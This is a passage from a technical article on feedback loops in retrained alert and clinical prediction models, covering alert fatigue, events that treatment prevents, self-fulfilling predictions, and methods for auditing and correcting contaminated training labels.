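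Taori and Hashimoto tested this on two image tasks. In the first, half of the images showed dogs, and the model began with a small δ. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share it classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown to ten times its original size.

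The second task was to label people in photographs of activities such as cooking. In the tracked group of activities, about 70% of the people were labelled "female", but the first model predicted "female" about 90% of the time. With a δ of roughly 20 points, the bound allows a share of 110% even when half the labels are independent, so it rules out nothing. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 95% of the time when half the labels were independent and 97% when a fifth were.

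How a model handles uncertain cases partly explains the difference. Suppose two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a dataset are nurses and the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the likelier label will label them all as nurses, so the next dataset will contain too many nurses. If the model instead labels a random two-thirds of the pictures as nurses, it will preserve the balance. Some models, including the one in the dog experiment, behave roughly this way without explicitly choosing at random.

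Alert thresholds work more like the model that calls everyone a nurse. In the score-band example, a 7% chance of an event always produces an alert and a 4% chance never does. In the main worked example, the model flags 6.3% of cases although only 2% are real events, which suggests a δ of at least 4.3 points. If operators accepted every alert, the bound would allow the flagged share to exceed the true rate by 8.6 points if half of the new labels were independent, and by 86 points if only one in 20 were.

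In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) studied decisions such as college admissions, retraining a model on many of its own labels and a few independent labels from people. The share of applicants the model accepted rose in every round, and it approached 100% on many of their datasets when there were only five human labels for every 100 from the model. Applicants also changed their behaviour to suit the model, which contributed to the increase, so an alert system wouldn't necessarily need the same proportion of independent labels.

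Correct labels can also accumulate fast enough to outweigh the wrong ones. Adam and colleagues found that performance on simple artificial data fell at first but recovered as the model received more correctly labelled examples. Their models didn't recover in the same way on hospital data, which is harder to learn from.

### Operators who correct the model

Retraining on operators' decisions can improve a model if the operators correct enough of its mistakes. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, describe a company that repeatedly trains a model to copy the decisions people make with its help. Each new model will be better than the last if people improve on the model's suggestions, and worse if they make worse decisions than the model would alone. In either case, quality stops changing when people no longer raise or lower the average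 quality of the model's output.

In an experiment, 1,408 people solved puzzles with suggestions from one of six models, or with none. In each puzzle, they chose from 18 items to pack as much value as possible into a bag with a weight limit. People who saw suggestions worth 72% of the best possible value reached 89%. Those who saw suggestions worth 92% reached 93%, which was not significantly better than the suggestions. A model repeatedly retrained on people's solutions would therefore settle at around 92%, slightly above the 91% that people achieved without suggestions.

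This is encouraging, but nobody retrained a model on participants' answers during the experiment, and the 92% estimate assumes that each new model copies people perfectly. The puzzles were also unusually easy to check, because the screen displayed the value of both the participant's solution and the model's. Most operators can't compare an alert with the truth so directly. Even with both values displayed, some participants submitted a solution worth less than the model's suggestion.

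Operators' labels can also be more accurate than the model's alerts and still make the next model's scores worse. In the score-band example, treating every alert in the upper group as a real event would give 280 wrong labels out of 300, and operators reduce that to 86. But the old model scored these cases close to their true probability of 7%, whereas a model trained on the operators' labels will score them at 34%.

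If operators have consistent blind spots, the model will gradually acquire them. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate examples, pass them to a human or automated checker, and retrain on those the checker accepts. An image model that started with 500 handwritten digits produced much clearer ones after 40 rounds of this, while the same model without a checker deteriorated severely. In their theoretical analysis, however, the model eventually converges to the checker's beliefs, including any errors. A stricter checker changes how fast the model converges but not what it converges to. Generating digits is very different from flagging events, but operators who check alerts play a similar role. Early improvements therefore don't guarantee that later retraining will help.

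Giving more weight to the best operators doesn't fully solve this. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on clinicians' decisions to override it, but warns that such weighting amplifies any bias the most skilled clinicians share. Clinicians who accept recommendations without evaluating them also push the system towards whatever it already recommends, until it has learned which clinicians to rely on.

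### How dismissed events disappear from the queue

Alert fatigue drives the loop in the opposite direction. Suppose one type of alert appears 200 times a month and 40 of those alerts are real, so the model correctly scores it at 20%. Operators, tired of seeing it, now confirm only 4 of the real alerts and 2 of the false ones, so only 3% of the new labels are positive.

If each monthly retraining gives the latest labels as much weight as all the earlier ones together, the score will fall to 11.5%, then 7.3%, 5.1% and 4.1%. At the fourth retraining it drops below the 5% threshold and the alerts stop. Until then, a rested team could reverse the decline by confirming the real events again. Afterwards, nobody reviews these cases and the database stores them all as negatives, including the 40 real events that still happen each month, so the score keeps falling towards zero.

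This is the suppression drift that Ndichu and colleagues warn about, except that it happens without anyone writing a suppression rule. Adam and colleagues say that their 2022 results also apply, with the direction reversed, when missed events corrupt the labels, as they do after the alerts stop. The earlier period doesn't fit their definition of error amplification, because the model was right and the operators introduced the error.

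*Learning from Disagreement* describes the same problem in clinical recommendations and warns that the usual checks can miss it. The override rate is low, and the model appears consistent and well trained, even if it is failing an important group of patients. An alert system would also look healthier, because its apparent precision would rise once the type of alert that operators usually dismissed had gone.

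Wrong confirmations are easier to discover than wrong dismissals. They lead to more false alerts, which a more sceptical operator may eventually question, whereas wrong dismissals remove the alerts that could have exposed the mistake. Wrong dismissals do leave the team with fewer alerts to review. At ten minutes each, losing 200 alerts a month frees about 33 hours, which operators may use to label the remaining alerts more accurately, though this won't bring back the type that disappeared.

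Both loops can operate in the same model. In Taori and Hashimoto's photograph experiment, the model came to predict women more often for activities that already skewed female and men more often for those that skewed male. Similarly, an alert model could become overconfident about high-scoring alerts that operators accept too readily and stop flagging familiar ones that they dismiss. The total number of alerts might hardly change, so the organisation should track each type of alert separately across model versions.

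A dropped alert type may return if the missed events are discovered another way, such as through customers' complaints, and then disappear again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is at least one half and always 1 when it is lower, so repeated retraining makes the model alternate between 1 and 0 forever. An alert system could behave similarly if tired operators dismissed the events it flagged and complaints revealed the ones it missed. The model would stop flagging that type of event after one retraining and start again after the next, sending the alerts back to operators who were still dismissing them.

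## Retraining on outcomes: when acting on an alert changes the event

An organisation that distrusts its operators' verdicts can train on later outcomes instead, such as whether the patient deteriorated or the machine broke down. This removes most wrong confirmations, because an operator who believes a false alert can't record a deterioration that never happened. But operators act on alerts before anyone knows the outcome, and an action that works changes it.

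### Prevented events look like false alarms

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis up to six hours ahead. If clinicians prevent the drop with fluids and hydrocortisone, the model later seems to have overestimated the risk.

The model looks worse as the team prevents more events. Suppose operators in the main worked example act on every alert they confirm, and acting on a true alert prevents the event half the time. The two middle columns describe the same operators as before, who confirm 90% of the true alerts they read.

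| | Nobody acts | A third of alerts unread | Every alert read | Every alert followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on | 0 | 84 | 126 | 140 |
| Events prevented | 0 | 42 | 63 | 70 |
| Events in the records | 200 | 158 | 137 | 130 |
| Model's apparent precision | 22% | 16% | 12% | 11% |
| Model's apparent recall | 70% | 62% | 56% | 54% |

The model is identical in all four columns. When operators read every alert, its true precision is 22%, but it measures 12% using outcomes and 43% using the operators' verdicts. The overloaded team's outcome data is cleaner than the careful team's because the overloaded team prevents fewer events. Operators who follow every alert prevent the most events and so contaminate the most outcome labels.

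Deference also affects cases without an alert. If staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance and check those patients less, some who would have been fine may deteriorate. If 1% of the 9,310 non-events without an alert became events this way, the month's total would rise from 200 events to about 293.

Retraining on these outcomes lowers the scores of the patients whom alerts help most. Suppose a group of patients has an 8% risk without treatment, the alert threshold is 5%, and clinicians prevent half of the group's events. A model retrained on the latest records gives the group a score of 4%, so the alerts stop. The risk then returns to 8%, and the next retraining brings the alerts back. Including older data slows this cycle. Unlike events that tired operators dismiss, the events that clinicians had been preventing show up in the records once the alerts stop, because patients are then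 harmed.

Many models score each case repeatedly. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) point out in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that responding to the first alert changes the patient's later measurements as well as the outcome. A model that rescores patients every hour will therefore receive inputs that differ from those in the records used to develop it.

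Public health services face the same problem when they replace a model. While developers were preparing version 4 of a score that predicts emergency hospital admission, GPs in Scotland could already see version 3 and might act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* lists this as a practical difficulty in releasing the new version.

Acting on an alert is less of a problem for retraining when the model detects something already present. Blocking a card doesn't change whether the flagged payment was fraudulent, although it may prevent later frauds. If a maintenance engineer replaces a worn part before it fails, the records will show no breakdown, but the engineer can still inspect the old part for damage.

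### A simulation of 130,000 intensive-care admissions

The best-known estimate of the damage from retraining on outcomes comes from Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, later published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They used records from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and a hospital in Boston to simulate three situations:

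1. A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it on the resulting outcomes.
2. A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then develops a new model to predict death.
3. A hospital uses both models at once.

In the first situation, they divided the records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period and simulated its use in the next, changing some correctly predicted deaths to survivals. The share they changed, called the effective intervention rate, represents how often clinicians follow a correct alert and prevent the event. They tested rates from 5% to 75%, with zero for comparison. After each retraining, they reset the threshold so that the model flagged 90% of recorded deaths.

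They then measured specificity, the share of cases without the event that the model leaves unflagged. This is 1 minus the false positive rate, or 95% in the main worked example. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a summary of the published study, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

These are relative losses. In the 2022 version, specificity fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining at an effective intervention rate of only 5%, a relative loss of 39%. Out of 1,000 survivors, the retrained model would flag 730, up from 560 before retraining. AUC also fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

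Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 60% when acting on alerts had no effect on outcomes, 48% when the rate of prevented deaths was 5%, and 41% when it was 50%. Preventing ten times as many deaths increased the loss of specificity only from 12 to 19 percentage points, which suggests that something else caused much of the loss.

One possible explanation is neglect. Vaid and colleagues assumed that staff would pay less attention to patients without an alert, so they also changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths at every effective intervention rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 90 of them and 504 of the survivors. An effective intervention rate of 5% removes four or five deaths from the flagged group. Neglect adds about four to the unflagged group, where the model now misses 14 deaths instead of 10. To flag 90% of deaths again, the hospital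 has to lower the threshold enough to catch four of those 14. If the 14 deaths were spread evenly through the unflagged group, this would mean flagging more than a quarter of that group, and specificity would fall from 44% to about 31%.

This rough calculation comes close to the simulated result, but it assumes the comparison model's data contained no neglect. Vaid and colleagues say retraining does harm even with little or no neglect. They also evaluated each new model on data that still had the altered labels, so some of the measured loss may come from the test data rather than the model.

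The second situation caused smaller losses, but it means that acting on one model's alerts can contaminate the data for a model the hospital hasn't built yet. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours, so preventing the injury could also prevent the death. When half of the correct kidney alerts were effective, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%, and its AUC from 0.86 to 0.83.

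In the third situation, the simulation treated a prediction as invalid once clinicians had acted on the other model's prediction for the same patient. At the highest rate of action, this rule invalidated 5,841 of 23,053 kidney predictions and 6,962 mortality predictions. The share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell by about a quarter. Much of this drop comes from the rule itself, since many treatments would leave the other prediction roughly right. The advice that hospitals recalculate a patient's scores after a major change in treatment is still sensible.

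### An estimate from CHARTwatch

Vaid and colleagues had to assume how often clinicians prevent an event, whereas Colacci and colleagues tried to measure it in a study of 100 CHARTwatch alerts. The clinicians surveyed had already expected the patient to deteriorate in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in another 30, and disagreed in 34. The patients' charts showed that clinicians took more action, such as tests, treatments and specialist consultations, when they agreed with the alert.

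An alert probably changes care least when the clinician already expected the deterioration or doesn't believe the prediction. Colacci and colleagues judged that an effective intervention rate of about 10% best matched what they observed. At that rate, a single retraining changed the model's AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over repeated retrainings. (Whether CHARTwatch helps patients is a separate question.)

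The 10% is uncertain. If it represents ten alerts out of 100, chance alone would allow a true rate of roughly 5% to 18%. Chart reviewers can see what clinicians did after an alert, but they have to judge what would have happened otherwise. The percentage is also higher when only correct alerts are counted. If a third of alerts are correct, preventing ten events per 100 alerts means preventing 30% of the correctly predicted events. The rate will also change as clinicians tire of the alerts or come to trust them more, so a hospital can't measure it once and rely on that figure.

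The two studies used different metrics, which explains part of the gap between their results. AUC depends on how all patients are ranked, while specificity at 90% recall depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring patients who die. Adam and colleagues recommend the false positive rate over AUC for detecting feedback loops.

The choice of measure can't fully explain the difference, because Vaid and colleagues' AUC fell by eight points at half of CHARTwatch's estimated rate. Their simulation also included neglect of unflagged patients and used a threshold that flagged 90% of deaths. In the CHARTwatch simulations of different intervention rates, the model flagged 70% of events, so at a rate of 10%, successful treatment would remove only 7% of events from the data. The patients and outcomes also differed. The CHARTwatch result is a better guide to what happens on a general ward, while the larger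 losses show what could happen if unflagged patients receive worse care.

### Dropping the contaminated outcomes

Colacci and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. Before retraining, they removed every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, because treatment might have prevented the deterioration. They concluded that removing these patients may help.

However, the remedy can make the retrained model badly overestimate risk. In the worked example with every alert read, it would remove all 490 false alerts as well as the 63 prevented events. The only flagged patients left in the new training data would be the 77 who had the event anyway. The retrained model could then treat similar patients as almost certain to deteriorate, when their true risk is 22%. AUC might barely change, because these patients already had the highest scores. Anyone using this method should therefore also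 check the predicted probabilities and the number of alerts on data that the model hasn't influenced.

Vaid and colleagues instead removed patients whose alerts clinicians had acted on, whatever the outcome. This keeps the false alerts that clinicians ignored, but it requires a record of who acted on which alerts. Without one, the hospital might have to exclude every flagged patient. They also tried giving the model data on which patients had received an intervention because of an alert, but models tended to rely too heavily on it. In the first situation, the remedies mostly restored the balance between precision and recall but not specificity. In the second, they made no noticeable difference at high intervention rates.

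### Predictions that make themselves true

Some models lead clinicians to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients to whom a model gives at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After several years of similar decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now puts such patients' chance of survival at 0%. If ECMO had improved in the meantime, the hospital would have no data to show it.

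The size of this effect depends on how far clinicians defer to the model. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% chance of surviving with treatment and no chance without it, but the model predicts that nearly all will die. If clinicians withhold treatment from half of them at random, about 15 survive. If clinicians follow every prediction, nobody survives and the prediction appears perfect. Those 15 survivors are the only evidence that the model was wrong, and they survived because some clinicians ignored it. Alert fatigue also weakens this loop, because a prediction that a clinician never reads can't lead them to withhold treatment.

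Acting on a prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which acting on a prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. If a patient would have died despite treatment, withdrawing it doesn't change whether the patient survives, but the hospital still can't tell from its records whether this was a patient whom treatment would have saved.

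*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a prediction that they would do poorly. This reduces the amount of data. Doctors may also have treated these patients because they saw some reason for hope, so they may do better than the untreated patients would have done with treatment.

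### A harmful model with a rising AUC

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients without its accuracy falling. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with terminal cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then continues treating only those with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best.

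Some invented numbers show what happens to the AUC. There are 100 patients in each group:

| | Survivors before the model | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, treated throughout | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour, treated only before | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises. For a model with only two possible scores,

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of survivors with the higher score − share of deaths with the higher score)

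Before the change, 60% of survivors and 40% of those who died had slow-growing tumours. Afterwards, the shares were 75% and 33%. Withdrawing a helpful treatment from the group with the worse outlook always widens this gap, because the other group's outcomes stay the same. This happens regardless of how accurate the model was before deployment, so a good AUC at that stage doesn't prevent it.

The same reasoning explains when a change in AUC is good or bad news:

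| Before the model | With the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Nobody treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

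Most alert systems resemble the last row, since they prompt extra treatment for high-risk patients. A falling AUC may then mean the treatment is working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility changes how to interpret results like the University of Michigan's low AUC for the Epic sepsis model.

The table applies only if the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups using one feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. In practice, AUC can also fall because the model has gone out of date. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for working out afterwards whether a model released without proper testing did harm.

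They also prove, under similar assumptions, that a model can't have improved treatment decisions if it is well calibrated (its predicted event rates match the actual rates) both before and after deployment. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. A well-calibrated model that changes outcomes must therefore become miscalibrated after deployment.

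In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would detect the change, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. But if the hospital then retrains the model, the new model will predict 20% and pass the check. Its AUC will still be 0.71, and patients with fast-growing tumours will still go untreated.

### Checking accuracy when treatment hides the outcome

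When a model predicts what will happen without extra treatment, checking it only on patients who received none can be misleading, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have high scores, and clinicians treat 80 of them and nobody else. High-scoring patients then make up 10% of all patients but only about 2% of untreated ones. Even if the model became badly wrong for high-scoring patients, its average error among untreated patients would hardly change.

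One correction is to give more weight to untreated patients of the kinds that clinicians usually treat. An untreated patient who had a one-in-five chance of going untreated counts five times. But the hospital has to estimate these chances, which change as clinicians' trust changes. When clinicians treat nearly everyone with a high score, the few left untreated can dominate the result.

Feng and colleagues instead monitor conditional measures, which compare patients with similar scores. If the model predicts a 20% risk, the auditor checks whether about 20% of untreated patients with that score have the event. The shortage of untreated patients with high scores then only makes the check take longer. Their method adds up the differences between predictions and outcomes as patients arrive, and signals a problem when the running total grows larger than chance would explain.

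The method requires one of two assumptions. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that treated and untreated patients with the same score would have had the same risk without treatment. This holds if clinicians decide whom to treat from the score alone. If they also consider recorded facts such as age, the auditor can compare patients who match on those too. The assumption fails if nurses treat the patients who look worst and nobody records how those patients look.

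The second assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows for such unrecorded judgments as long as their effect stays the same. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 20%, and 20 would have the event without treatment. Nurses treat 50 of the patients, including 14 of those 20, so only 6 of the 50 untreated patients (12%) have the event. This is eight percentage points below the true risk, but if that gap stays constant, a rise to 17% would mean the true risk had risen to 25%.

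Alert fatigue can break this assumption. If tired nurses treat only 20 of the 100 patients, including 8 of those who need treatment, 12 of the 80 untreated patients (15%) will have the event. The rate has risen from 12% to 15% although neither the model nor the patients have changed, and the auditor may blame the model. An audit should therefore track both the model's accuracy and how often clinicians respond to alerts.

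Deference slows detection for a different reason. In most of Feng and colleagues' simulations of clinicians' trust, higher trust delayed detection of a problem because few high-risk patients went untreated. With high trust, the weighting method never detected it. Regular retraining can also interfere with monitoring. The paper's 2022 version, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, warns that the hospital must keep its monitoring data separate from the data it uses to update the model.

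They also tried the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients. It signalled a problem in late 2020, when the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. It did not identify which change was responsible. A continually retrained version of the model triggered no signal, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. An AUC of 0.59 is still weak, so the trial demonstrates the monitoring method better than it supports retraining.

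*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares six monitoring methods on simulated hospital readmissions, where clinicians can book a follow-up appointment for patients at high risk. A simple check that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to signal a problem when the whole population changed, partly because the model's apparent precision had already dropped on deployment, but it could be among the slowest when only some patients were affected. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the most sensitive looked for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme. This method doesn't require every kind of patient to have some chance of going untreated, but it can react to small errors that were there from the start.

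These methods detect a change without measuring the model's current accuracy. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*, offer a way to estimate it. In their simulations, apparent precision was off by about 65% in relative terms when the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. They correct it as follows:

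true precision = apparent precision − (change in the event rate caused by the model / share of cases flagged)

In the worked example where operators read every alert, apparent precision is 12.2%. The model flags 6.3% of cases, and the alerts prevent 63 events in 10,000 cases, which lowers the event rate by 0.63 percentage points. Dividing that reduction by the share of cases flagged gives 10 percentage points, and adding this to the apparent precision gives the true precision of about 22%.

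It is hard to know that the alerts prevented 63 events. Ansari and colleagues estimate the model's effect from how many more patients receive treatment and how well the treatment works, which requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome. The formula also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. If staff neglected unflagged patients and caused 93 extra events, the model would increase events by 30 overall, and the formula would give a precision of about 7%, further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

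## Auditing and updating the model with less contaminated data

By the time an organisation wants to retrain, the old model has influenced both its operators' verdicts and its outcomes. The organisation can't undo that, but it can collect a small set of labels that the model did not influence and use them to check the rest. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze the old model.
2. Draw an audit sample of flagged and unflagged cases for reviewers who don't see the model's output.
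3. Compare the reviewers' verdicts with the stored labels to estimate label error.
4. Choose the data for the update.
5. Simulate several updates in a row.
6. Compare the new model with the frozen one on clean cases.
7. Decide whether to release it, using a rule set in advance.

Freezing a model means saving it with its threshold, data-processing code and original training data. The organisation can then run the old model on new cases and return to it if an update fails. The original data are especially valuable because operators may have labelled them before any alerts existed.

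Some models that seem out of date don't need retraining. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, note that a technical fault can make an accurate model seem to have deteriorated. If a software update has moved one of the model's inputs to a new field, the team should reconnect the input without changing the model.

### Drawing the audit sample

In the worked example, operators who read all 630 alerts confirm 273. If blind reviewers judge a random 200 of those alerts, they should find about 44 real events, while operators will have confirmed about 87 of the same 200. The estimated precision would then be 22%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, which rules out the 43% calculated from operators' verdicts.

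The reviewers should see each case as it stood when the model scored it. The file must not include the score, the operator's verdict or any later treatment that would reveal that there was an alert. Flagged and unflagged cases should be mixed together, as in a test of deference.

Missed events are much harder to estimate. A uniform sample of 500 of the 9,370 unflagged cases should contain about three of the 60 missed events, so each one found represents about 19 among all the unflagged cases. Estimated recall would be 88% if the audit found one missed event and 55% if it found six. About a quarter of such audits would find at most one or at least six.

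It is more efficient to sample heavily just below the threshold, where most missed events are likely to be. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases contain 50 of the 60 missed events, and the auditor splits the 500 reviews equally between this group and the rest:

| Group | Cases | Reviewed | Real events expected in sample | Weight of each case | Estimated real events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
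| Alerts | 630 | 200 | 44 | 3.15 | 140 |
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 250 | 12.5 | 4 | 50 |
| All other cases | 8,370 | 250 | 0.3 | 33.5 | 10 |

Each reviewed case's weight is 1 divided by the chance that the auditor selected it. Without weights, 13 events in 500 reviews would give an estimate of about 240 missed events instead of 60.

This design should find about 13 missed events instead of three, and it cuts the standard error of the estimate from about 33 events to 22. That is still large for a total of 60, so the auditor should combine several audits before drawing conclusions about recall. The auditor should not move all 500 reviews close to the threshold. Doing so would make the estimate for that group more precise, but the audit could never find events that the model fails to recognise at all, because those have low scores.

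Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the low-scoring group. If reviewers wrongly labelled 2% of the non-events in this group as real, the weighted estimate would count about 167 non-events as missed events. A second reviewer should therefore check every event found there.

At ten minutes a case, 700 reviews take 117 hours, more than the 105 hours operators would need to read a whole month's alerts. An organisation might spread the work over three months, at 39 hours a month.

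### Estimating label error

The auditor next compares the blind verdicts with the stored labels. The auditor can expect to find that operators confirmed about 40 of the 44 real events in the alert sample and about 47 of the 156 non-events, a wrong-confirmation rate of 30% with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

The average can hide errors in opposite directions, so the auditor should calculate separate rates for each score range and alert type that has enough cases. A rate based on 40 false alerts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is another reason to combine results from several audits.

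Blind review works best for events that were already present when the model scored the case, because a reviewer can't be certain whether operators prevented a later one.

### Testing for a loop without blind review

In their 2020 paper, Adam and colleagues propose a cheaper check, which compares apparent recall before and after launch. Apparent recall is the share of positive labels that belong to flagged cases. When operators confirm false alerts, all the extra positive labels belong to flagged cases, so apparent recall rises. The test statistic is

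t = (r₁ − r₂) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are apparent recall before and after launch, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive labels, and s is their pooled standard deviation.

Suppose an organisation eventually learns of all 200 real events from other records, and operators wrongly confirm another 147 alerts. Apparent recall rises from 140 out of 200 (70%) to 287 out of 347 (83%). Here t is about −3.5, which would very rarely happen by chance.

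Adam and colleagues tried the test in simulations with different amounts of training data. With only 100 training cases, the test detected the loop after 30 to 40 new cases, but by then the false positive rate had already risen from 5% to 25%. With 1,000 training cases and the same starting rate, detection took 440 new cases, and the false positive rate had hardly moved. A model trained on more data therefore leaves more time to notice the problem.

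The test is useless when every positive label comes from an alert, because apparent recall is then always 100%. It can also miss a loop when operators prevent events, because prevention lowers apparent recall and may cancel the rise from wrong confirmations. A real improvement in the model also raises apparent recall. A positive result is a good reason to start a blind audit, but it doesn't show which labels are wrong.

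### Choosing the update data

Keeping the original data dilutes the wrong labels. Suppose the organisation starts with six months of clean data containing 1,200 real events, and each month after launch adds 126 correct positive labels and 147 wrong ones. Six months after launch, 31% of all positive labels are wrong. If the organisation had used a sliding window, keeping only the latest six months of data, 54% would be wrong. The advantage shrinks over time, and after two years of adding data, 46% of positive labels are wrong.

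The choice between keeping all the data and using a sliding window also affects how often it is safe to update. In 2022, Adam and colleagues compared updates after every 500, 1,000 and 2,500 new cases, using an income dataset and intensive-care records. When they kept all the data, update frequency made no significant difference. When they used a sliding window, frequent updates did considerably more damage once the original cases had dropped out of it.

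Older data can be worth keeping even when the labels are clean. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, predicted weeks of dangerously high blood sugar in 496 young people with diabetes. Retraining on all past data gave an average AUC of about 0.65, compared with about 0.61 when they retrained on only the latest batch or didn't retrain. A random subset of past data, no larger than a typical batch, did almost as well as the full set. An organisation that can't store or process everything could therefore keep a random selection from every period.

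A more drastic option is to drop every flagged case from the new data. This was the most effective remedy on the hospital records in both of Adam and colleagues' studies, and in the 2020 study it came closest to an ideal method that removed only the wrong labels. However, it improved AUC on those records even without a feedback loop, so part of the benefit came from something else.

However, dropping alerts also removes most of the real events from the new data. In the worked example, dropping 630 alerts removes 140 of the month's 200 events. Adam and colleagues' simulated hospital still recorded the deaths that its model had missed, so some positive cases remained. An organisation that relies on operators' verdicts would have no positive cases left, so an update would train the model as if events had stopped.

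(The method tested at CHARTwatch drops only flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and has the opposite fault of making flagged patients look too risky.)

Verdicts that operators record before they see the model's output are a better source of positive labels. Adam and colleagues suggest collecting them for a random fraction of patients, since collecting them for everyone would disrupt the work. They would record the clinician's opinion again straight after the prediction, to measure the prediction's influence, and leave cases with unreliable predictions out of the update.

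### Why it is hard to find the wrong labels

Removing only the wrong labels would waste less data, but the methods that Adam and colleagues tested in 2022 were poor at finding them. Leave-one-out testing, which trains the model with and without each case, works poorly when many similar cases share the same error. In the score-band example from the section on retraining, removing one of the 84 wrong confirmations leaves 83 similar ones in the data, so the model's predictions barely change. Data Shapley is more thorough because it averages a case's effect over many subsets of the data, but it was no better at finding these errors. Adam and colleagues left both methods out of their later comparisons because both needed a lot of computing for little benefit.

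Another approach drops the positive cases with the lowest scores, on the assumption that a confident model is usually right. In the 2020 study, this did worse than dropping positive cases at random. Adam and colleagues had assumed that the model's initial predictions were well calibrated and that the patients did not change over time, and concluded that at least one of these assumptions was probably wrong.

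Random dropping removes positive cases at random until the expected number remains. In the 2020 simulations, it was nearly as good as dropping every flagged case, but it corrects only the number of positives. In the worked example, operators record 273 events where the organisation expects 200. Dropping 73 at random leaves about 92 real events and 108 wrong confirmations, so more than half of the positives are still wrong. The overloaded team records only 182 events, so the method would drop nothing, although 98 of them are wrong.

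### Reweighting and correcting the labels

Reweighting keeps every case but gives some less influence. The method that Adam and colleagues tested checks, at each step of training, whether learning from a case also reduces the model's error on a small clean dataset. Cases that don't help get little or no weight. On the hospital records, dropping all flagged cases was the only method that worked better. But reweighting took the most computing. When there was no error amplification, it also did worse than ordinary retraining because it slowed learning from new data. An organisation should therefore confirm that it has a feedback loop before using this method.

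Hausman's correction is simpler. Economists developed it for surveys in which some people misunderstand a question or lie. If a is the chance that a non-event gets a positive label, and b is the chance that a real event gets a negative one, then

chance of a positive label = a + (1 − a − b) × chance of a real event

The team trains the model so that its predicted chance of a positive label matches the stored labels, and uses the chance of a real event as the score. In the group just above the threshold, 34% of cases have positive labels, and operators confirm 30% of the false alerts and dismiss 10% of the true ones. The corrected chance of a real event is (0.34 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 7%, which matches the true rate.

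The result depends heavily on a, the wrong-confirmation rate. With the audit's margin of seven points, a could be anywhere from 23% to 37%, which would put the corrected chance anywhere from 16% to below zero. The rates must also be estimated from flagged cases, and they apply only to those cases.

Adam and colleagues used one error rate for all cases and assumed that b was zero. The correction still helped on the hospital records, though less than reweighting did, and it helped a little on the income data. They recommend it where error amplification is a risk, because it takes almost no computation and works alongside other remedies. An organisation with audit results can improve on this by using separate error rates for different kinds of alert.

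### Simulating several updates

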